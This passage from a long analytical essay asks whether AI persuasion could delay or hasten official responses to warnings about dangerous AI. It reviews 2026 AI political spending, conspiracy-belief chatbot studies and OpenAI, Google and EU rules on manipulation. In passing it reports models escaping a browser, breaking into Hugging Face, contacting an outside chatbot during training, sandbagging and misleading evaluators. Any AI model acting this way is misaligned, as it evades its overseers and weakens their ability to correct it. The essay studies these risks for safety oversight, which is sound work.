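The number of people a campaign can reach is another limit. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing their Meta advertisement to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. This would cost roughly $4 million at the prices they paid. A campaign with more money would need another way to reach people.

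We can't infer much from these prices about the cost of persuading a regulator, who may receive the argument for free. But the estimate is some evidence against the idea that AI has already made it much cheaper to change public opinion.

### What the AI industry's money bought in 2026

The AI industry has relied mainly on conventional political spending. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, spent $79 million of AI-related money across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic supports a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

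The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes an observer who noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result.

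In November, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Election results may be the wrong measure. Molly White, a writer who tracks the spending, argues in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one of the spending's main purposes is to send a message to other candidates. A politician who drops an AI bill for fear of an $8 million campaign would not appear in any count of wins and losses. But the threat does not always work. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked the AI super PACs in his campaign and won a state senate seat.

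These sums don't include lobbying, which tends to be less visible and can target the few people who draft a rule. Still, the elections suggest that money can't easily buy public support for an industry that many voters distrust. AI-written arguments would face the same distrust if voters knew who had paid for them.

### From decades to months

The length of the delays over tobacco and lead can't be applied directly to AI dangers. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, and lead's effect on children's intelligence was hard to measure, so people could doubt the harm for a long time without looking absurd. Some evidence about AI is available much sooner. Anyone who watched Astra break out of a browser would find it hard to argue for ten years that no AI could do it. Doubt about whether an AI system's goals are dangerous could last much longer.

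A proportional comparison is more useful. If persuasion explains the whole difference between Britain and Germany, it at least doubled the time Britain took to respond. In the response-rate model used earlier, doubling the time would reduce the chance of acting within 12 months from 70% to 45%, so human persuasion could do that much damage without AI.

Some delays don't get shorter when the interval does. The lawsuit over leaded petrol took more than two years. If a court suspended a rule during a lawsuit that long, the delay would outlast a 12-month interval, and a company with good lawyers might then not need AI persuasion.

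AI could matter more for campaigns that used to take years to build. The tobacco companies started their campaign nearly four years after the papers of 1950, and then had to recruit scientists and pay for studies. A campaign that slow would start too late in a 9-month interval. AI can write the rebuttals, briefings and technical objections within days of a warning. It can't supply the reputation of a well-known physicist, although a company that already employs respected scientists wouldn't need it to. AI's speed is also only a partial advantage, since the influencers who attacked the chip bill moved quickly with no sign of AI.

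AI could also reduce the advantage of rich industries. Bero notes that sponsoring and criticising research is expensive, which helps explain why companies did more of it than public health groups. If AI makes the work cheap, small campaign groups will gain more than tobacco companies, which could always afford it.

The possibility with the least precedent is that investigators take advice from the product they are investigating. The nearest human equivalent is probably Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist who ran the lead industry's laboratory and was for decades the main authority on lead's toxicity. When Patterson submitted his paper in 1965, the journal asked Kehoe to review it. Kehoe recommended publication so that others could demolish it, and a year later he was the industry's main witness before the Senate. An AI assistant that many officials consulted could have similar influence in far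 more offices. Its bias might also be harder to detect than Kehoe's, because his critics could see who employed him.

A short interval would also leave investigators less time to do their work properly. In 1925 the lead industry stopped selling the additive while the expert committee investigated, so the delay did not expose the public to more of it. But the committee hurried, studying 252 garage workers, drivers and others for only seven months. It warned that longer exposure might produce different results, yet still let sales resume. A committee investigating an AI warning might have even less time, and a company would only have to persuade it that the early results were reassuring.

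## Could the same ability make warnings heard sooner?

An AI assistant that could reassure a hurried committee could also explain a danger to it. In the rate model, persuasion that speeds up a response has a negative *r*, and it raises the chance of acting in time by less than an equal slowdown lowers it. So the size of the benefit matters, as does whether it is easier for AI to lead people to the truth than away from it.

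### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that AI can correct stubborn mistakes comes from research on conspiracy theories. Psychologists had often explained such beliefs as meeting needs, such as certainty or control, and so expected evidence to have little effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, explain why, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4 Turbo about something else.

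Confidence fell by about 20%. In the two main experiments, it fell 16.8 and 12.3 points further than in the control group. In the first, 27% of the people who had argued with the AI ended up below the middle of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not noticeably faded when the researchers asked again after ten days and after two months. Conversations about political issues, by contrast, lost most of their effect within a month.

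The exact figures need some caution because the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper in 2026. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for screening participants, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September, which cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still show a drop of about 20% that lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not involved in the study, reproduced the results with students in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

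Later experiments mostly found smaller drops. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found a drop of 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs that most experts reject. It made no difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or an expert.

Knowing whether the partner was an AI did make a difference for theories about Covid-19, which may feel more personal. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that participants' confidence fell 7.9 points further than the control group's when they knew their partner was an AI, and 13.8 points further when they believed it was a person. A health agency that openly used a chatbot to explain a warning might therefore lose some of the effect.

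Even beliefs tied to a political party can shift. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had AI check the claims of 1,802 Republicans who believed in fraud in the 2020 election, and those who believed most strongly changed the most. (Costello, Pennycook and Rand took part in most of this research, so Nyhan's and Ballot's results are the most useful independent checks.)

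*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversations work by changing one feature at a time. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did halving the length of its replies, though the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about 6 points. When the AI had to argue without facts or reasoning, the drop shrank from 10.9 points to 3.8.

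A single message tailored to a person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. This matters for warnings because getting people to hold a long conversation with a chatbot is hard. An agency could instead use AI to write one well-informed letter in reply to each objection it received.

### When the facts are still coming in

A chatbot discussing the Kennedy assassination can draw on 60 years of evidence, but a new warning comes with much less. The closest test is Costello, Rabb and colleagues' *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), which includes two experiments on recent events. The first took place 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and the second about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

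The conversations lowered confidence in conspiracy theories about these events by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with a plain list of the known facts. So AI can help people interpret an event within days, although the effect is about half as large as for older theories.

The AI's method is less encouraging. Almost nothing was known about the gunman who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on advising caution while the facts were unclear. That is good advice about a conspiracy theory, but a chatbot could give much the same advice about the first sign of a dangerous AI model, where the advice would favour delay.

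Giving up a false belief is also different from accepting a true one. The conversations did not clearly raise trust in the official explanation of the attack on Trump, perhaps because officials had barely offered one yet. After Kirk's death, when officials had more to say, the conversations raised trust in their explanation by about 5 points. People have to accept a warning before they act on it, so this smaller effect on trust may be more relevant than the effect on false beliefs.

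### Does the truth have an advantage?

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each to an AI that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows how many points participants' confidence in the theories changed.

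| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models were allowed to invent evidence, arguments against a conspiracy theory were not consistently more persuasive than arguments for it. Participants rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative than the one that argued against it. GPT-5.2 was the exception because it usually argued against the theory even when told to argue for it. The people it was supposed to convince ended up 14 points less confident in the theory.

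Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate gave the truth an advantage of more than two to one, partly because the model then sometimes argued against the false theory it was supposed to support. But it could still raise belief in a false theory by choosing true but misleading facts, which a fact-checker would find hard to object to.

Arguing for the truth worked better on some other measures. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguing in favour. The share of people who said they would post online in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after any of the models argued for it. People seem to be careful about repeating claims that might embarrass them. That caution holds back false rumours, but it could also hold back a true warning that sounds far-fetched.

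The truth had a smaller advantage in another experiment. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people reasoning questions with known answers. An adviser, either GPT-5 or another participant, then argued against the answer each person had chosen. Human advisers won people over 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. GPT-5 won people over 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

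Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be right or wrong, and it has just convinced someone. From these figures, the chance that it was right is:

- for a human, 0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.33) ≈ 66%
- for GPT-5, 0.78 ÷ (0.78 + 0.63) ≈ 55%.

Being convinced by GPT-5 was therefore only slightly better evidence that it was right than a coin toss. Users of a real assistant would do better, but mostly because it is right far more than half the time, not because they could tell when it was wrong.

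People can learn which advisers to trust if they find out the right answers. In another of these experiments, people who learned the answer after each conversation came to follow an always-right AI 67% of the time and an always-wrong AI 21% of the time. Without that feedback, people followed the always-right AI 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time. Somebody who asks an assistant about a danger that has not happened yet gets no such feedback.

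### Tools for better judgement

Tom Davidson's Alignment Forum post *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* proposes using this ability defensively. The experiments on feedback suggest one method, in which an AI would argue for both true and false answers to questions that experts have already settled, and tell people each time it had fooled them. Regulators could practise this way before any warning arrived. Nobody seems to have tested whether the skill would carry over to unsettled questions.

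Lukas Finnveden's *What's important in "AI for epistemics"?* (2024) has the broader aim of getting developers to steer AI towards helping people find things out, so that those who make important decisions have informed and unbiased beliefs. "Epistemics" here means how people and societies form beliefs.

Forecasting is probably the most advanced of these uses. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI systems with professional forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about 20 points in spring 2025.

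AI forecasts could help people notice a danger earlier, since AI systems can update thousands of estimates every day. They also provide the feedback that Jones and colleagues found people need, because anyone can check last month's forecasts. But the systems' track record comes from questions that are resolved within months. A government would have to trust that they were equally good at predicting an unprecedented catastrophe.

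Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, propose using AI to help large numbers of people discuss public decisions. Online platforms such as Pol.is already group thousands of opinions as they come in, and language models could summarise and translate them. The researchers warn that AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views. They also think good deliberation is slow by nature, so their proposal might do more to improve the response to a warning than to speed it up.

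### Is delay the easier side to argue?

Even if AI can argue equally well for acting and for waiting, the arguments may not have equal effects. The usual view is that delay has the advantage, because somebody who wants it only has to create doubt, but some decisions favor the argument for acting. If a single official will act once a danger seems at least 50% likely, and now puts it at 45%, a good argument for acting will change the outcome and a good argument for waiting won't.

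Delay does have an advantage when several people must all agree. Suppose five offices must approve a measure and each is 90% likely to do so, independently of the others. The measure then has a 59% chance of passing. A persuader who lowers one office's chance of approving to 50% reduces this to 33%, while one who makes that office certain to approve raises it only to 66%. The delayer can also choose whichever office is easiest to influence, while the advocate needs all five to approve. This advantage comes from the procedure, so a rule that automatically restricts a model after a failed test would remove or even reverse it.

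Political spending often favours delay too. A company knows what a restriction would cost it, but the people who would be protected can't pay for a campaign because they don't know that they are the ones at risk. The AI industry is unusual because some of its money supports safeguards. In Alex Bores's race, the network that Anthropic supports outspent its rival.

The finding that facts persuade best suggests that AI persuasion should help whoever is right, but only if they have the facts. When a warning is about an AI model, the company that built it usually holds most of the evidence at first. Outsiders can ask several AI systems to check one another, and debates between opposing AIs did help human judges. But the systems won't catch errors that come from a blind spot they all share.

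Manipulation can also backfire. After the AI had talked people into a conspiracy theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told them that the AI had misled them and had it correct its false claims. In the first experiment, people's confidence in the theory then fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before they talked to the AI.

But these people heard the correction within minutes. In Los Angeles, journalists did not publish their investigation of the emails about gas heaters until more than eight months after the vote. A nine-month warning interval would have been nearly over by then.

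A faster response is also not always better. People found the AI that argued for conspiracy theories more informative, and the researchers suggest this was partly because surprising claims seem to contain more new information. False alarms could spread for the same reason. If governments then acted on one and nothing happened, officials would remember that when the next warning came, as Europeans remembered swine flu when Covid-19 arrived.

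### What happened to AI warnings in 2026

The year 2026 offers a rough test, since many people warned about AI and governments had time to react. The public already leaned toward caution. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup reported the same year that 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

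On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, as did Elon Musk.

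Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposes legislation that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause, but the wait would lengthen the warning interval. In the rate model, if the interval grew from 9 months to 12, the chance of acting in time would rise from 59% to 70%.

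President Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. Sacks questioned Amodei's motives instead of disputing the danger, and people can make that argument without AI. His criticism may be partly fair, because large companies can usually afford to comply with new rules more easily than smaller rivals.

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators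 inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, too long for a 12-month interval even if Congress passed the bill immediately.

This is little reason to think that anyone suppressed the warnings, since heads of rival companies repeated them in public and legislators wrote bills in response. The delay came later, when somebody had to decide, and it needs no special explanation. Only about four months had passed since the letter, and California took more than seven months to adopt a law against fake comments, even though hardly any legislator opposed it.

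On the other hand, AI persuasion could have slowed Congress down without leaving any sign. Nobody knows how many staff asked an AI assistant about the bills, or what it told them. The people who gave these warnings were also unusually hard to ignore. If a junior employee's manager had relied on an AI summary that left out a failed test, that employee would not appear in this record.

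## Do company safety rules and laws treat persuasion as this kind of danger?

No major company safety rule or law explicitly requires AI companies to check whether their models influence the people who handle warnings. The rules that cover persuasion mostly concern direct harm, such as election interference, although some could also apply to weakened oversight.

### OpenAI's persuasion category

Persuasion was one of four dangers that OpenAI (2023) tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The others were cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. OpenAI defined four levels of persuasive ability:

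- *low*: as persuasive as a low-quality article
- *medium*: as persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person
- *high*: as persuasive as someone who can change a whole country
- *critical*: able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interest.

Judging by the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, today's models have passed the medium level, because AI moved opinions much further than random members of the public did. They are well short of the critical level, since fewer than half of the people who initially opposed a position supported it afterwards. Nobody has worked out how to test for the high level. The lack of a test would have mattered, because OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release only models that scored medium or lower with their safeguards in place.

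OpenAI was mainly worried about direct harm, such as the effect on elections. But it classed tests of deception, which are relevant to oversight, as tests of persuasion, and it noted that the four dangers were likely to interact.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible*: there is a believable way for AI to cause the harm.
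2. *Measurable*: tests can show how close a model is to causing it.
3. *Severe*: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. *Net new*: people could not have done it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not say which ones it failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company would rely on instead, including investigations of covert influence campaigns and limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying.

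In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that persuasion had failed the fifth criterion. Mowshowitz accepted that a harm is less urgent if people can deal with it after it starts. But they have to want to deal with it, and with persuasion "you (and others) would be persuaded not to". A strong enough persuader could also convince people that it wasn't a strong persuader.

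This objection applies better to future systems than to present ones. When Costello and colleagues told people that an AI had misled them, most of the false belief disappeared. But even a temporary delay can do permanent damage. If persuasion delays the response to an engineered virus by three months and the warning interval ends after two, changing everyone's mind in the fourth month won't help. Persuasion could therefore meet the fifth criterion by delaying the response to another danger. It would meet the second less easily, because nobody has measured this kind of delay.

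The 2025 framework already covers indirect dangers. Its "Research Categories" include model abilities, such as deceiving overseers, that do no direct harm but could undermine safeguards against other dangers. OpenAI also warns that a model good enough at hacking could damage the company's ability to track every other risk. OpenAI could reasonably have included persuasion on the same grounds.

### OpenAI's second framework

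OpenAI brought manipulation back into its rules on 28 May 2026, in a separate document written to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. The document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy.

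OpenAI's document sets three levels of capability for each of the three other dangers it covers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control), but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it.

Monitoring is a sensible way to find covert campaigns, as OpenAI did with the one about data centres. It is less useful for protecting oversight, because an official who asks for a summary of a safety report looks like any other user, and the company's own evaluators work with a model before its release. OpenAI's rules on loss of control cover part of this gap, because their levels depend partly on how well a model can deceive people and evade monitoring.

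When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Manipulation therefore appears in the document OpenAI wrote for regulators, but not in the Preparedness Framework, which guides the company's own decisions about the most dangerous models.

On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first Astra results, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had already isolated its research computers more strictly, begun training models to be honest at more stages of development, and expanded automatic monitoring, which takes about 20% as much computing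 power as the work being monitored.

None of these changes concerned persuasion directly, although more honest models should be less likely to mislead evaluators. No rewritten framework seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses the three dangers the company has tracked since 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

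### Google's threshold

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls this threshold exploratory too.

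A safety evaluation could count as a high-stakes context, so the wording might cover harm to oversight. But Google classes manipulation as misuse, which means someone using a model to cause harm. A model that misled evaluators for its own reasons would fall under a separate level for models capable of stealth. A sycophantic assistant that nobody was misusing would not clearly fall under either category.

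In April 2026 Google added lower levels for weapons and for models with the wrong aims, but not for manipulation. The lower levels are meant to catch significant risks before they become severe.

Google also says how well a company should protect dangerous models from theft. For a highly manipulative model, it argues against very costly security, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. It also argues against higher security for a model that greatly helps hackers, partly because society could adapt if the model were stolen.

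Both arguments assume that people will notice the danger and respond, and persuasion might weaken their ability to do so. If AI made society slower to adapt, there would be more reason to strengthen security around models that can hack, even if those models had not become any better at hacking.

Google recognises that one ability can make several dangers worse. It warns that models able to speed up AI research may reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks". The same warning could apply to manipulation.

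### The study behind Google's tests

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues on which Google bases its tests. The studies compared an AI with information cards and involved more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. Only some of the AI systems had explicit instructions to manipulate people.

The researchers asked people for their views and tested their behaviour, for example in a simulated investment. They also counted how often the AI used manipulative tactics, since a model may use them often without succeeding.

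The AI manipulated most when told to. It was least effective on health, where researchers tested whether it could change which dietary supplements people preferred. Success on one subject did not predict success on another, so a test about investments can't show whether the same model could mislead people about a safety report. King also cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

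Google has used these methods to test its own models. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, it concluded that the model had not reached the manipulation threshold. That is reassuring about one older model's ability to manipulate the public, but it gives little indication of what would happen if a safety team used a newer model to write its reports.

### Europe's code and Anthropic's position

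The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering the danger. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Companies that sign the safety chapter must assess their most capable models for four "systemic risks", including harmful manipulation. The definition covers attempts to influence "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations.

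A minister deciding whether to restrict a model is clearly such a decision-maker, and the head of a company's safety team arguably is too. OpenAI wrote its own definition partly to comply with the code, but left those words out and gave only public campaigns as examples. This matters because evidence from elections suggests the public is hard to reach, while officials have to read what companies send them.

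Even the code concerns "strategic" distortion, so it would not obviously cover an assistant that gave thousands of officials the same honest but mistaken advice. The AI Act itself bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. To apply that ban to a late response to a warning, a regulator would have to prove that the technique caused the delay and that the delay caused the harm. California's law on advanced AI does not list manipulation among its catastrophic risks, though it lists a model evading its developer's control.

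In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but judged that persuasion was still too poorly understood for the company to make commitments about it. Researchers have since learned a lot about how AI changes opinions, but very little about how this affects oversight. Anthropic has to assess manipulation anyway because it has signed the EU code.

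The table compares what the wording of each rule covers.

| Rule | Direct harm from persuasion | Weakened oversight | Slower response to other dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Partly, through tests of deception | No, but it notes that dangers interact |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No, left to other policies | Partly, as a subject for research | No |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Yes | Partly, under loss of control | No |
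| Google, April 2026 | Yes | Partly, under stealth | No |
| EU code, 2025 | Yes | Yes, if overseers count as decision-makers | Not named, but possible |

### Testing one danger at a time

Companies have good reasons to test each danger separately. OpenAI explained in 2023 that this lets specialists design the tests and lets the company act as soon as any one score rises.

But testing for each danger separately can miss persuasion that weakens the response to another danger. If a model slightly played down reports of cyberattacks, and many officials who used it responded late, neither a hacking test nor a manipulation test would reveal the delay, because one measures attacks and the other measures changes in individual people's beliefs and behaviour.

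A test of the combined danger would have to measure what people decide and how long they take. Teams of regulators or company staff could respond to a realistic warning before a deadline, each using the ordinary model, a version slanted to play down the danger, or no AI. The teams without AI would show whether an honest assistant speeds up the response. Researchers could also hide a serious problem in the evidence and record whether each team found it.

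The results would give a first estimate of *r*, the share by which persuasion slows a response. Suppose 60% of teams with the ordinary model restrict the system before the deadline, compared with 45% of teams with the slanted one. The share that fail to act is then 40% and 55%. In the rate model, the response rate is proportional to the natural logarithm (ln) of that share, so:

*r* = 1 − ln(0.55) ÷ ln(0.40) ≈ 0.35

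With an *r* of 0.35, the chance of acting within 12 months would fall from 70% to 54%, assuming the exercise reflected real decisions.

Such a test would be expensive. Researchers would need roughly 170 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size, and they would have to repeat the test for other dangers.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Even if a company can't measure how much persuasion slows its decisions, it can make some of them before a warning arrives. That helped with Astra, because OpenAI had settled the wording of its Critical level for cybersecurity almost 16 months before the first results.

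The rule for uncertain cases may matter even more. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, as it did with Astra on 7 August. Under that policy, doubt leads to stronger safeguards, so the tobacco companies' strategy of keeping a question open would fail. Anyone who wanted to avoid the safeguards would have to convince OpenAI that the model was clearly below the threshold.

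Similarly, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority monitoring alert is false.

Stopping a model can still take longer than that. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an incident on 20 September in which a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI now stops such work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, so there is no person at that step for the model to persuade.

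A company may also fail to apply a safeguard to a model that needs it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what it could do. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Nobody can set a threshold for a danger they haven't thought of. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a continuing search for such dangers, and Mowshowitz criticised the company for no longer mentioning them explicitly in 2025.

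### Pressure on the rules themselves

Setting a threshold in advance means that people have part of the argument while they write the rules. This is partly an improvement, because they have more time to check claims and hear from opponents. But a mistake in a rule can last much longer than the effect of a conversation. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, no level of persuasive ability has been enough on its own to require safeguards since the company removed persuasion as a category in April 2025. There is no sign that AI influenced that decision.

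Revisions can also make a rule stricter. In 2023, one way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025 the company changed this to many well-protected critical systems. Mowshowitz considered the cyber thresholds essentially unchanged, but nobody could test a model on all software, so the new wording probably made it easier to classify Astra as Critical. (The other way to reach that level stayed the same.)

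Someone also has to decide whether a test result meets the definition. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders makes a recommendation based on the scores and other evidence, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Persuading a few of these people, perhaps through an AI summary of the test results, could be enough to change the decision.

They also have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considers the 2025 version clearer than the old one but not much of a commitment, because it generally doesn't state how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards will work.

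Arguments may soon play a larger part in these decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Ideally, they would produce a *safety case*, a structured argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Because AI could help write the argument, reviewers would also need access to the test results and someone to argue the other side.

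Some rules also allow companies to relax their safeguards later. OpenAI may do so if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google may consider that its own model adds little risk if similar models with weaker protection are already available. It may also raise the score that triggers an early alarm if it judges that a model is still far from the dangerous level.

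These provisions are reasonable if the facts are right, since withholding something that everyone already has adds little safety. But people who want weaker safeguards can also see from them what to argue, such as that a rival has already released the same ability or that the alarm went off too early.

A company could protect its rules by applying stricter versions immediately but delaying looser ones, say for 60 days, while outsiders examined the reasons for the change. It could also forbid staff to use the model under review to help write the case for a change. The delay would keep an overly strict threshold in force for two more months, and defenders might have to do without a useful model during that time. Mistakes in laws could last much longer. Even a nearly unopposed bill can take seven months, as California's did, so a legislature that discovered a badly written threshold after a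 warning might not correct it before the interval ended.
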